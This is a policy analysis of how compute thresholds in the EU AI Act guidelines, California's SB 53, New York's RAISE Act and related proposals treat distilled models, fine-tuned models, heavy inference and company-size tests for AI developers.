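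The Frontier Model Forum has not taken a clear position on whether a teacher model's compute counts toward its student's total. Its *Measuring Training Compute* recommends adding up all the computation when a developer combines separately trained models and trains the combination further. Models that work side by side, such as a chatbot and its safety filter, count separately. A distilled student fits neither description, since it takes in the teacher's knowledge but none of its parameters. The Forum would also leave out abandoned versions of a model, because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". By that reasoning, the teacher's compute arguably should count, because distillation is meant to put information from the teacher into the student.

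Epoch AI has criticized policies that count only the student's training, but its own public estimates don't count much more. They include pretraining and later training but leave out "ancillary compute uses like synthetic data generation". This is a sensible way to keep consistent records of hundreds of models, many of which have few published details. But an EU regulator can't rely on Epoch's figure for a distilled model, because EU law may require counting more compute. Epoch's method would put the invented student at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Commission's would put it at more than twice that.

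Counting all three parts best reflects where the student's abilities came from, but it would be hard to do in practice. The teacher's 1.2 × 10^26 operations would count in full toward even a tiny student that trained on a thousand of its answers. A teacher may also have learned from an earlier teacher, whose training would then have to count. If the company trained ten students, it would count the same teacher ten times. Dividing the teacher's compute among them would reduce each student's total to 2.6 × 10^25, well below the American threshold. But the company could then lower every total further by training more students.

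Erben and colleagues warn that each regulatory definition gives developers an incentive to build models that technically comply with it but avoid its purpose.

### New York's distillation clause

The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered distilled models without requiring anyone to add the teacher's training operations to the student's. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of over $100 million, or a model made "by applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

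The $5 million floor excluded tiny students. Under the Commission's assumptions about H100 chips and a rental price of $1.80 per hour, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations. Training the invented student would cost about $6.1 million, just enough for the clause to cover it. But the bill defined compute cost as the cost of the "final training run", which would probably leave out data generation. It was also unclear how this definition applied to students that start from an existing model. One pass of R1's solutions through the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model would cost about $800. If that counted as the final training run, the floor would exclude the cheapest and easiest kind of distillation.

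The bill's definition of distillation caused further problems. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This included probability matching and training on written answers, but not reinforcement learning in which the larger model grades the smaller one's attempts. The bill also didn't specify how to measure size. DeepSeek, for example, distilled R1 into a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which is fewer than R1's total parameters (671 billion) but more than its active ones (37 billion). To decide whether two models had similar capabilities, a regulator would have had to test both, although avoiding such tests was one of the main reasons for using compute as the threshold.

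A developer could also have avoided the clause by distilling twice. The clause applied only to models distilled from one that had itself passed 10^26 operations and $100 million. If a company distilled a large model into a medium-sized one and then distilled that into a small one, the small model would have been outside the definition.

The most serious limit was that the bill's duties applied only to "large developers", defined as companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have had no duties, even though the result counted as a frontier model. It would have needed about 17 such models to become a large developer. In practice, the clause mainly covered the smaller models that large companies commonly distill from their own big ones, as Meta did when it used its Behemoth model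 to train the smaller Llama 4 models.

The March 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, removed the distillation clause, and its definitions don't mention distillation. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes most of the changes as aligning New York with California, so legislators probably dropped the clause to make the definitions uniform, not because they had decided that distilled models were safe.

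To revive the distillation clause, a drafter could set the minimum in operations instead of dollars, apply it to the distilled model's whole training history, and cover models distilled from other distilled models. The threshold for counting as a large developer would also have to change, or the clause would still not cover new developers.

### Whether SB 53 covers a distilled model

California's SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. A distilled model is a frontier model if its own training took more than 10^26 operations. It is less clear whether a student trained with less compute than that also qualifies if its teacher's compute is counted.

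According to the text that AGORA reproduces, the total "shall include" the original training run and later changes, such as fine-tuning, that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that trains a student from scratch hasn't modified the teacher, and the student's original training run is its own, so the teacher's training very likely doesn't count. If the company instead made its small model by deleting parameters from the large one and training what was left, the state could say that it had modified a preceding model. The large model's training would then count toward the total. Two small models with similar abilities could have very different totals because their developers made them differently.

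California could make two arguments for counting more compute. First, "shall include" doesn't have to mean "shall include only". Second, a frontier model is one trained "using" more than 10^26 operations, and the state could argue that a developer uses computation to train a student when it runs the teacher to write the training data. This second argument is reasonable for data generation, which the developer does specifically for the student, but weaker for the teacher's training, which may have finished long before anyone planned the student.

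New York's legislative history makes the broader reading harder to defend there. The legislature first wrote a separate clause for distilled models, then deleted it and adopted California's definition. A court could infer that the remaining words by themselves don't cover distillation. California's legislature passed SB 53 before New York made that change, so a California court would have less reason to infer this. But courts are often reluctant to impose penalties based on a strained reading, and a company that counted only the student model's training compute would have a good defense.

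If the company trained a teacher above the threshold, it is a frontier developer anyway and has duties for that model. (For a student that starts from an existing model, there is also the question of whether the earlier pretraining counts, which is a problem for fine-tuned models generally.)

### When the teacher belongs to another company

Any counting rule is hardest to apply when a company trains its student model on answers from a competitor's model, collected through the public interface that customers use. The company knows how many tokens it collected, but not how many parameters the teacher model has or how much compute was used to train it.

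For data generation, this hardly matters. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. If the Claude model had 450 billion active parameters, writing that much text would have taken

2 × (4.5 × 10^11) × 10^11 = 9 × 10^22 FLOP

This is less than 1% of the European threshold and less than a thousandth of the American one. Even if the parameter count were wrong by a factor of ten, the student's legal status would rarely change. The Commission's rule therefore makes almost no difference in this case. Only the teacher's training could add enough compute to change the student's status, and the Commission excludes it from the count.

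To count the teacher's compute, a legislature would have to rely on figures that the teacher's owner keeps private. Under a clause like New York's, the owner would only have to say whether the teacher was a frontier model. But a regulator would still have to prove where the student's training data came from. The student's developer may have broken the owner's terms of service and would have little reason to admit it. The developer might also not know the source, because it could have bought the data from a third party or gathered the teacher's answers from public websites.

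Distillation is common, and American companies use it on their own models. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorized distillation from the "adversarial" kind. That distinction matters for contracts and trade policy, but it has little place in a scope clause meant to track dangerous capabilities, because a student model trained with permission can be just as dangerous as one trained without it.

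It is hard to tell how much distillation has helped Chinese companies, and Epoch AI calls its own evidence patchy. It compared three ways in which a company with a tenth of a leader's compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying published or leaked ones, and training on the leader's outputs. It found the last explanation the most convincing, because leaders benefit from new methods too. But it doubted that distillation could close a tenfold gap, and noted that strong reasoning across many kinds of task still seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, also spent much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be odd if they were mostly copying.

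Saving compute lowers a Chinese developer's own total whether the savings came from distilling Claude or from designing a better model, so a drafter doesn't need to settle which it was to see how distillation affects a compute threshold. A lower threshold would cover more of these models without anyone having to prove how they were trained, although DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen below even the European threshold.

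A legislature could also require the teacher's owner, usually a large company that the law already covers, to tell the state when it detects distillation on the scale of 100 billion tokens of answers. The owner has the account records and knows how much compute the teacher took. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized transfer, and one of its reportable incidents involves someone gaining access to a model's weights. Neither provision covers a customer who collects answers, because the weights never leave the company. Under the new duty, the student's developer would still be outside the law, but the state would know that a strong model might exist below the threshold.

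## Handling fine-tuned models and heavy inference

A company can also download the weights of another developer's model, then either fine-tune the model or run it unchanged with more computation per answer. Either step can make the model much more capable while adding little or no training compute.

### Why a little training can do so much

A pretrained model usually contains more knowledge than its responses reveal. It has learned from worked solutions, code and scientific papers, but only to predict text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Fine-tuning can teach it to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives this explanation for gains in reasoning from little fine-tuning, and compares them with an earlier finding that 1,000 examples were enough to align a model's answers with users' preferences.

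*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) compares SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, before and after post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. Its score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on a set of math problems and from 49.6% to 70.5% on following instructions. Getting strong performance from the post-trained model also took much less additional information. Part of the gain may be specific to these tests, because the developers included both tests' training data in post-training.

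Fine-tuning a model can take very little compute. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one pass through the data took about 0.02% of the compute Alibaba had used to pretrain the Qwen model.

Fine-tuning probably needs even less compute when the base model is better. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which fine-tuning reaches its best performance exponentially faster when the base model starts with more of the relevant skill. The exact rate may not hold for real systems, but if the trend does, a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning will miss more fine-tuned models as open models improve.

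Fine-tuning can add only so much, so a model's pretraining compute is some evidence of how capable a fine-tuned version could become, even when the fine-tuning itself used almost no compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best scores developers reach after post-training rise consistently with pretraining compute, although the gain from post-training varies by task. *Continually self-improving AI* goes further, arguing that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability the model never acquired in pretraining. That may be too strong for long reinforcement learning runs, which give a model new experience to learn from.

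Fine-tuning can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, though a hosting platform's controls may remain.

### Three rules for modified models

California's SB 53 adds the compute used in later training to a model's original total. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. Modifications of any size count toward the total, but only a substantial one requires a new transparency report. The law leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial.

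Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that its provider develops further still counts as the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses one indicator of such a change, which is whether the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider takes on the full systemic-risk duties. Otherwise, its documentation only has to cover the modification.

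The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more operations on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat similar modifications differently. But a fraction also allows the largest changes to the most capable models before anyone else becomes responsible. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, one-third of that compute is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, more than six times the amount at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

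The one-third rule can also leave a model above the EU threshold without a clear provider. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total passes 10^25, but the second company used less than a third of the original amount.

In principle, the Commission could still find that a small modification made a significant change. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that this is a case-by-case judgment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more definite, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third compute threshold. The guidelines say that few modifications may currently do so.

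Under the vetoed SB 1047, as AGORA reproduces it, a company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new one. The original developer was meant to remain responsible for smaller fine-tunes. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi divided responsibility by cost alone, assigning it to the fine-tuner at $10 million or more and to the original developer below that.

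The bill's wording didn't quite achieve this, probably because of a drafting error. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" included fine-tuned copies made with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under the Commission's assumptions about H100 chips and a rent of $1.80 per hour, $10 million buys about 10^25 operations. Read literally, the clause therefore covered only copies made with roughly 1 to 3 × 10^25 operations and left out cheaper ones.

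### One company, three results

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has never trained a frontier model. It downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it with 1% of the compute originally used to train it, and releases the result. The table shows the outcome for a very large base model and for one about the size of DeepSeek's.

| Rule | Base model took 2 × 10^26 operations | Base model took 4 × 10^24 operations |
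|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The new total is 2.02 × 10^26. Whether the company is covered depends on whose compute counts | Nobody is covered, because the new total is only 4.04 × 10^24 |
| EU guidelines | The company is not a provider. The original provider keeps its systemic-risk duties | The company is normally not a provider. The original provider has lighter duties |
| SB 1047 | The company is not covered. The original developer was probably meant to be responsible | Nobody is covered, because the base model is not a covered model |

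The European row includes the word "normally" because the Commission uses a fixed figure if the company can't find out or estimate the original compute. For a base model without systemic risk, that figure is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. Fine-tuning the smaller model with 1% of its compute takes 4 × 10^22 operations, which exceeds this figure, so the company would become a provider after spending about $40,000 on chips. Fine-tuning the larger model would cost about $2 million, but the compute would still be below the corresponding fallback of 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

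A company can often avoid this uncertainty by estimating the compute from the base model's size and the amount of training text, if the original developer has published both. A drafter who wants a relative threshold could also require developers to disclose training compute when they release a model's weights.

Reinforcement learning creates another counting problem. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". But *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the work into three parts:

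C_total = C_search + C_learning + C_reward

Here C_search is the compute for generating attempts, C_learning is for updating the model, and C_reward is for scoring the attempts. If a company generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, each trained token takes about 20 operations per active parameter for generation and six for training. Leaving out generation would reduce the total, excluding scoring, by more than three quarters. The guidelines don't make clear whether generating attempts counts as a direct contribution.

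The Commission justifies its one-third rule by saying that the original provider of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee how a modification of that size will change the risk. That implies someone else should take responsibility after a large modification, but the original provider may not be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones either. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model on specialized data may add a skill that the original provider never tested.

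### Whose compute counts in California

Under SB 53, the fine-tuned version of the larger base model is probably a frontier model, because the definition doesn't require the same company to have done the original training and the later modifications. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the company in the example used 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of that amount.

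The state could reply that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the model's "technical specifications", which include the original run. Commentators also tend to count the original run together with later training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as covering both initial training and later modifications, though this leaves open who must have done the training. Curl (2025) writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that the statute seems to count the base model's compute when someone else fine-tunes it.

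The narrower reading fits the words "the person has used" better, and a company facing penalties could reasonably argue for it. The Illinois definition omits those words, so the argument is weaker there.

Both readings have drawbacks. Curl points out that counting the base model's compute could make Airbnb a frontier developer if it fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service. Leaving it out could exempt companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, even if they fine-tuned models close to the frontier. Ordinary fine-tuning would not bring smaller Qwen models, such as the one DeepSeek used, near 10^26 operations, so the Airbnb example is still hypothetical for them.

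Curl suggests counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business, though he acknowledges that this phrase would create its own ambiguities. He expects California's Department of Technology to make the change, but the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the department can only recommend it to the legislature.

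*More on SB 53* asks whether the original developer of an open-weight model must update its transparency report if a stranger substantially modifies the model. The developer might not know about the change or be able to identify who made it. The law's text suggests that the developer doesn't have to update the report, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a model, and the original developer isn't deploying the modified version. But if the stranger isn't a frontier developer, nobody has to publish a report for that version.

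A clearer clause would say whether compute used by other people counts, set a separate minimum for the modifier's own work, and define when a modified model becomes a new one. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that because the Commission does not define "model" clearly, it is uncertain whether some modified models are regulated. To deal with small fine-tunes, a legislature could require the original developer to test, before releasing the weights, how easily others could add dangerous skills or remove safeguards. That would work only if the law covered the original developer.

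### How more inference makes a model stronger

Inference is the use of a trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A model uses more compute during inference when it reasons for longer, makes many attempts and chooses the best, or works through a long series of steps as an agent. This does not change the model's weights, so it does not add to training compute.

A single task uses little compute compared with a training run. DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 × 10^13 operations to generate a 1,000-token answer, assuming two operations per active parameter for each token. Using 10,000 times as much compute on one hard problem would take 7.4 × 10^17 operations, less than a four-millionth of the compute used to train the model.

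Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this kind of scaling threatens the whole approach of using training-compute thresholds. Earlier research suggested that using ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as using three to ten times as much pretraining compute. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, which can be written as

equivalent training compute = C × m^0.7

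where C is the model's actual training compute and m is the factor by which someone increases its inference compute. For a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference, the formula gives about 6 × 10^26. Ord rounds this up to 10^27. By the same formula, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 130 times its usual inference to match a model trained with 10^26 operations.

These figures are rough. Using the range from the earlier research, the figure for DeepSeek-V3 could be anywhere from 30 to about 900 times. Extra inference helps most with problems that benefit from methodical reasoning, especially when the answer can be checked, as in mathematics and programming. It helps less with tasks that depend on knowing a fact.

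Ord also notes that many inference methods reach a plateau, after which more compute doesn't improve results. A model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase. Getting past these plateaus requires better methods, which Ord thought researchers were finding quickly. In one demonstration, OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini without reaching a plateau. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much either would have gained from extra inference alone.

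Plateaus in the gains from extra inference weaken the argument more for old models than for new ones, because developers can use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason productively for longer. That training counts toward the threshold, but it may take far less compute than the inference it makes useful.

Cost also limits heavy inference. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times as much inference costs $100. Ord expects the danger to appear first in a small number of important tasks that someone is willing to pay for. Heavy inference also makes open-weight models less attractive to misuse, because whoever downloads the model has to pay for the computation.

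### Can a law count inference?

In a September 2026 survey of compute-threshold regimes, covering the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's nonstatutory code of practice, Ansari found that none attached any duty to inference. The same is true of the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. These laws do regulate some uses of a model, such as a large developer's internal use, but only after the model's training compute has brought it within the law.

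Some inference, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning, already counts toward the training-compute total because it is part of training. But the AI Act's explanatory text limits the total to activities before deployment, so compute used to serve customers afterward doesn't count.

Counting all the inference a model performs for its users would mostly measure its popularity. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. A service generating 10 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek-V3 would pass 10^26 operations in about 135 days, even if users requested only recipes and short emails.

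A threshold based on inference compute per task would come closer to addressing Ord's concern. But a provider often can't tell where one task ends and the next begins, and a mathematician may use as much compute as someone planning a cyberattack. Ord's main objection to such a threshold is that it would depend on how people use a model, whereas current thresholds identify dangerous models. A developer couldn't know before release whether its model would be covered.

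Enforcement would also be difficult. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that commercial providers already use the basic technology behind 15. Those 15 are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates and its users aren't highly capable adversaries. Checking customers is harder for inference than for training because providers handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software, rather than long jobs booked by a few large clients. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy. Nobody could count operations for a model running on its user's own computer.

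Regulators haven't yet solved the easier problem of verifying training compute. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), found that no existing regime had an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report.

Ord offers a two-tier alternative that avoids counting inference. The law would cover models above 10^26 operations of pretraining, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to benefit from heavy inference. A developer could apply this test before release. But most leading developers now train their models to reason at length, so in practice the lower threshold would apply to most new models. Computation of 10^24 operations costs about $1 million at a rent of $1.80 per chip-hour. At that threshold, the law would cover DeepSeek-V3's successors, along with many small companies that legislatures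 have tried to spare.

A simpler improvement would apply to developers that SB 53 already covers. The law doesn't specify how much inference a company must allow when it tests a model for catastrophic risk. The legislature could require the company to state the amount and to test with at least as much inference as its customers can buy.

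## Adding a company-size test

When a developer distills or fine-tunes a model, or relies on heavy inference, a regulator may be unsure how much compute to attribute to the model. The company's size is often easier to establish, so a company-size test, a condition based on a developer's revenue or spending, seems like a natural fix for a compute threshold. Whether it helps with efficient models depends on whether the law applies when either condition is met or only when both are.

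Suppose a law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations *and* earn more than $500 million a year. Adding the revenue test to the compute threshold can only take developers out of the law, because they must now meet both conditions. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose best model took 6 × 10^25 operations is exempt with or without the revenue test, however low the revenue figure is set. The law would cover that company if the legislature wrote *or* instead of *and*, or replaced the compute threshold with the revenue test.

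California, New York and Illinois all require a developer to meet both the compute threshold and the company-size test. Their legislators wanted to spare small companies, not to catch efficient models. The compute threshold already gives small companies some protection because large training runs are expensive, as *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, notes.

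### How SB 53 came to use revenue

In early July 2025, California's SB 53 had no revenue test. It applied to "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual revenue of $100 million as a second condition, to avoid overburdening startups. The bill had only one category of developer, so a startup below that figure would have had no duties under it.

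By September, legislators had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and created a lighter tier of duties for developers that exceed the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold. In its second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among the changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents. The table shows the effect on three developers, each with a model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations.

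| Developer's annual revenue | Early July 2025 | After the July amendment | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | No duties | Lighter duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Lighter duties |
| $2 billion | All duties | All duties | All duties |

The final law therefore asks less of the $300 million company than the amended July bill did, but more of the $50 million one.

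The September bill also limited a large developer's duties to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This change mattered more for efficient models than the revenue figure did. In the July version, the duties covered all of the developer's foundation models. The developer could leave a model out of its safety protocol, but it had to explain publicly how it decided that such models posed no material catastrophic risk. It also had to publish a transparency report for each new foundation model it released.

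California's July wording would have required a company already covered by the law to publish a report on a new model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, but the enacted law does not. Restoring that wording would cover efficient models from such companies without changing the compute threshold or the company-size threshold.

The revenue test also has weaknesses. It counts the gross revenues of a company and its affiliates from all sources in the previous calendar year, and applies when they exceed $500 million. A carmaker with that much revenue would therefore be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model, while a laboratory funded mainly by investors might not be. A company whose revenue jumped from $200 million to $5 billion this year would not qualify until January. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral have each raised billions of dollars while earning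 far less than OpenAI or Anthropic. If one of them had less than $500 million in revenue and trained a model above the compute threshold, California would not require it to write a safety framework.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the exemptions for startups and smaller companies, which it described as less likely to develop powerful models. That is a fair description of companies that are short of money, but a company with no revenue can still have enough money to train a very large model.

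### Four developers under five rules

The choice of test matters most for developers that are large by one measure and small by the other. The next table compares four invented developers:

- a large firm with $2 billion in revenue, whose biggest model took 3 × 10^26 operations;
- another firm with the same revenue, whose biggest model took 6 × 10^25;
- a laboratory with no revenue that spends $1.5 billion of its investors' money on research each year and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26;
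- a small foreign laboratory that trained a model with 3 × 10^24 operations and lets anyone download it.

The revenue test is $500 million. The compute threshold is 10^26 except in the last column, where it is 10^25 and the law covers only firms that pass the revenue test.

| Developer | Compute only | Revenue only | Both | Either | 10^25, large firms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm, 3 × 10^26 model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
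| Large firm, 6 × 10^25 model | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Well-funded lab without revenue, 2 × 10^26 model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Small foreign lab, 3 × 10^24 open model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A rule that requires meeting both the compute and company-size thresholds covers only one developer. SB 53 uses that rule for its heavier duties and a compute-only rule for its lighter ones, so neither set of duties applies to the second large firm, whose efficient model falls below the compute threshold.

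An "either" test covers the most companies, but read literally it would include a supermarket chain that has never trained a model. The legislature would have to limit it to companies that train general-purpose models, and even then it could include a bank that had built a small one for customer service. A lower compute threshold for large firms avoids most of this problem, because few companies outside the AI industry have a reason to use 10^25 operations, but it misses the laboratory without revenue. Keeping the 10^26 threshold for everyone and adding a 10^25 threshold for large firms would cover the first three developers but not the bank.

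No version covers the small foreign laboratory, whose model used about as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3. The laboratory is small by every measure in the table, so changing the revenue threshold or switching between "and" and "or" would not cover it unless the threshold were low enough to cover ordinary startups too.

A drafter also has to change which models the duties cover. Suppose a legislature made revenue the only test for a large frontier developer but kept SB 53's definition of a frontier model. The firm with the efficient model would then have to write a framework for managing its frontier models, but the framework would cover nothing because none of the firm's models meet that definition.

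### Regulating companies by what they spend

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose entity-based regulation, by which they mean rules that apply to a business because of its own characteristics and address its risky activities as a whole. Their sample clause, which doesn't mention training compute, covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

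They argue that a high enough spending threshold would exempt small companies, and that it would need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. A spending test would also cover the laboratory in the table that has no revenue, which a revenue test misses. Kaplan's account of how much compute now goes into experiments and other work also supports a spending test, because a company's total research budget may be a better indicator of its position than its largest training run.

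Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that training compute is becoming harder to define. Long training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy of the model, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the repeated stretch twice. If models come to learn continuously after release, ordinary use might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a covered model that discovers a much better design for AI models, which the developer uses to train a successor with less compute than the threshold. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether the origin of its design makes the successor a covered model. Each of these questions has several defensible answers, and different states could choose different ones.

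They also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm from a company with weak security, or an employee might sabotage the systems a company uses to monitor its models. A group of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. A law that imposes duties only for individual models above a threshold could miss all of these dangers.

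American law already treats some industries this way. Much of banking law applies to the bank rather than its products, because those products can become risky overnight if the bank's internal controls fail. Regulators instead approve new drugs product by product, because a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous when the manufacturer changes its procedures. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks, because their systems change constantly after release and one compromised process can affect every model the company makes.

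This approach would also remove the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, which the European Union does with its one-third rule. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability in any of its models. It would also report between those dates if it made a decision likely to add substantial risk, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

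Ball made a simpler argument in a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Compute costs money, so developers try to use less of it even when no law applies, and a compute threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Companies generally want to grow, so a size test is less likely to become outdated. But in the same essay, Ball doubted that rules covering only the largest companies would do much for safety, since those companies already tested their models seriously and smaller ones would soon match them. The 2025 proposal covers much the same group, so it makes more sense if its main purpose is to inform the government about risks at the frontier, which Ball and Ramakrishnan describe as arguably the chief task of regulation for now.

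They answer two objections. The first is that a company could evade the test by dividing $1.8 billion of research between two subsidiaries, each spending $900 million. They reply that courts and regulators have long experience with such maneuvers, through tests of common control in banking and of integrated enterprises in labor law, and that an artificial split would be easy to notice with so few companies at the frontier. That answer is persuasive, but their sample clause refers only to "an individual or entity". Adding SB 53's words "together with its affiliates" would deal with the problem more directly.

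Ball and Ramakrishnan offer fewer solutions for models behind the frontier. If many small developers could build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, regulating the largest spenders would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this. Strict limits on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They support heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and they argue that the leading companies would still need oversight because their systems would pose risks that others did not.

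The second objection matters most for efficient models. Better algorithms reduce the research budget a follower needs, much as they reduce training compute. A spending test would cover an efficient model from a company like Anthropic, but not a similar model from a company that spent $100 million catching up.

Research spending is also hard to measure. A company may use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. If a cloud provider gives a laboratory $900 million of computing credits and the laboratory spends another $300 million in cash, whether it has passed $1 billion depends on how the law values the credits. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition also depends partly on whether a developer foreseeably aims at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which a company could dispute for some of its projects. Accountants are used to allocating costs,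 and the law could require them to value donated compute at market prices. Still, companies and regulators would argue about which dollars to count instead of which operations.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would also consider alternatives to a pure spending test. One is to combine spending and compute thresholds, covering developers that meet both or developers that meet either. Another, which they call a possible intermediate step, is to apply company-wide duties to any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. SB 53's July text came close to this second design.

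A self-regulatory organization, a body that writes rules for its own industry under government supervision, could also use a company-size test. A 2026 proposal published in Lawfare would require all frontier developers to join such an organization and follow its rules. The membership rules would still have to define a frontier developer, which means choosing between compute, revenue and spending.

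### Anthropic's proposal for large developers

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal scope clause that combines all three measures. A developer would be covered if it met this condition:

training compute > 10^25 FLOP **and** (AI revenue > $500 million **or** AI research spending > $1 billion)

Both dollar figures are annual, and the revenue figure would rise with inflation. Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, confirms that the rules would apply only to models above 10^25. The duties go well beyond SB 53's. Covered developers would have to hire independent evaluators and publish a risk report at least every six months, and the government could block or deter dangerous releases.

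This clause covers the first three of the four hypothetical developers, assuming that the large firms earn at least $500 million in revenue from AI. The laboratory without revenue qualifies through its $1.5 billion research budget. The clause covers the same developers as the "either" test, except for the supermarket chain.

Anthropic's earlier *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested revenue on the order of $100 million, or research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion. The later proposal multiplied the revenue figure by five and dropped capital spending, which would have included the cost of building data centers.

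David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, has been the best-known opponent, and his complaint is older than the proposal. In October 2025, he blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily follow, which would remove competition from startups and open models.

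The debate shifted to the threshold itself in October 2026, after Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks added that the threshold was about a hundred times below the 10^27 operations associated with leading models and would burden small developers more than rich ones.

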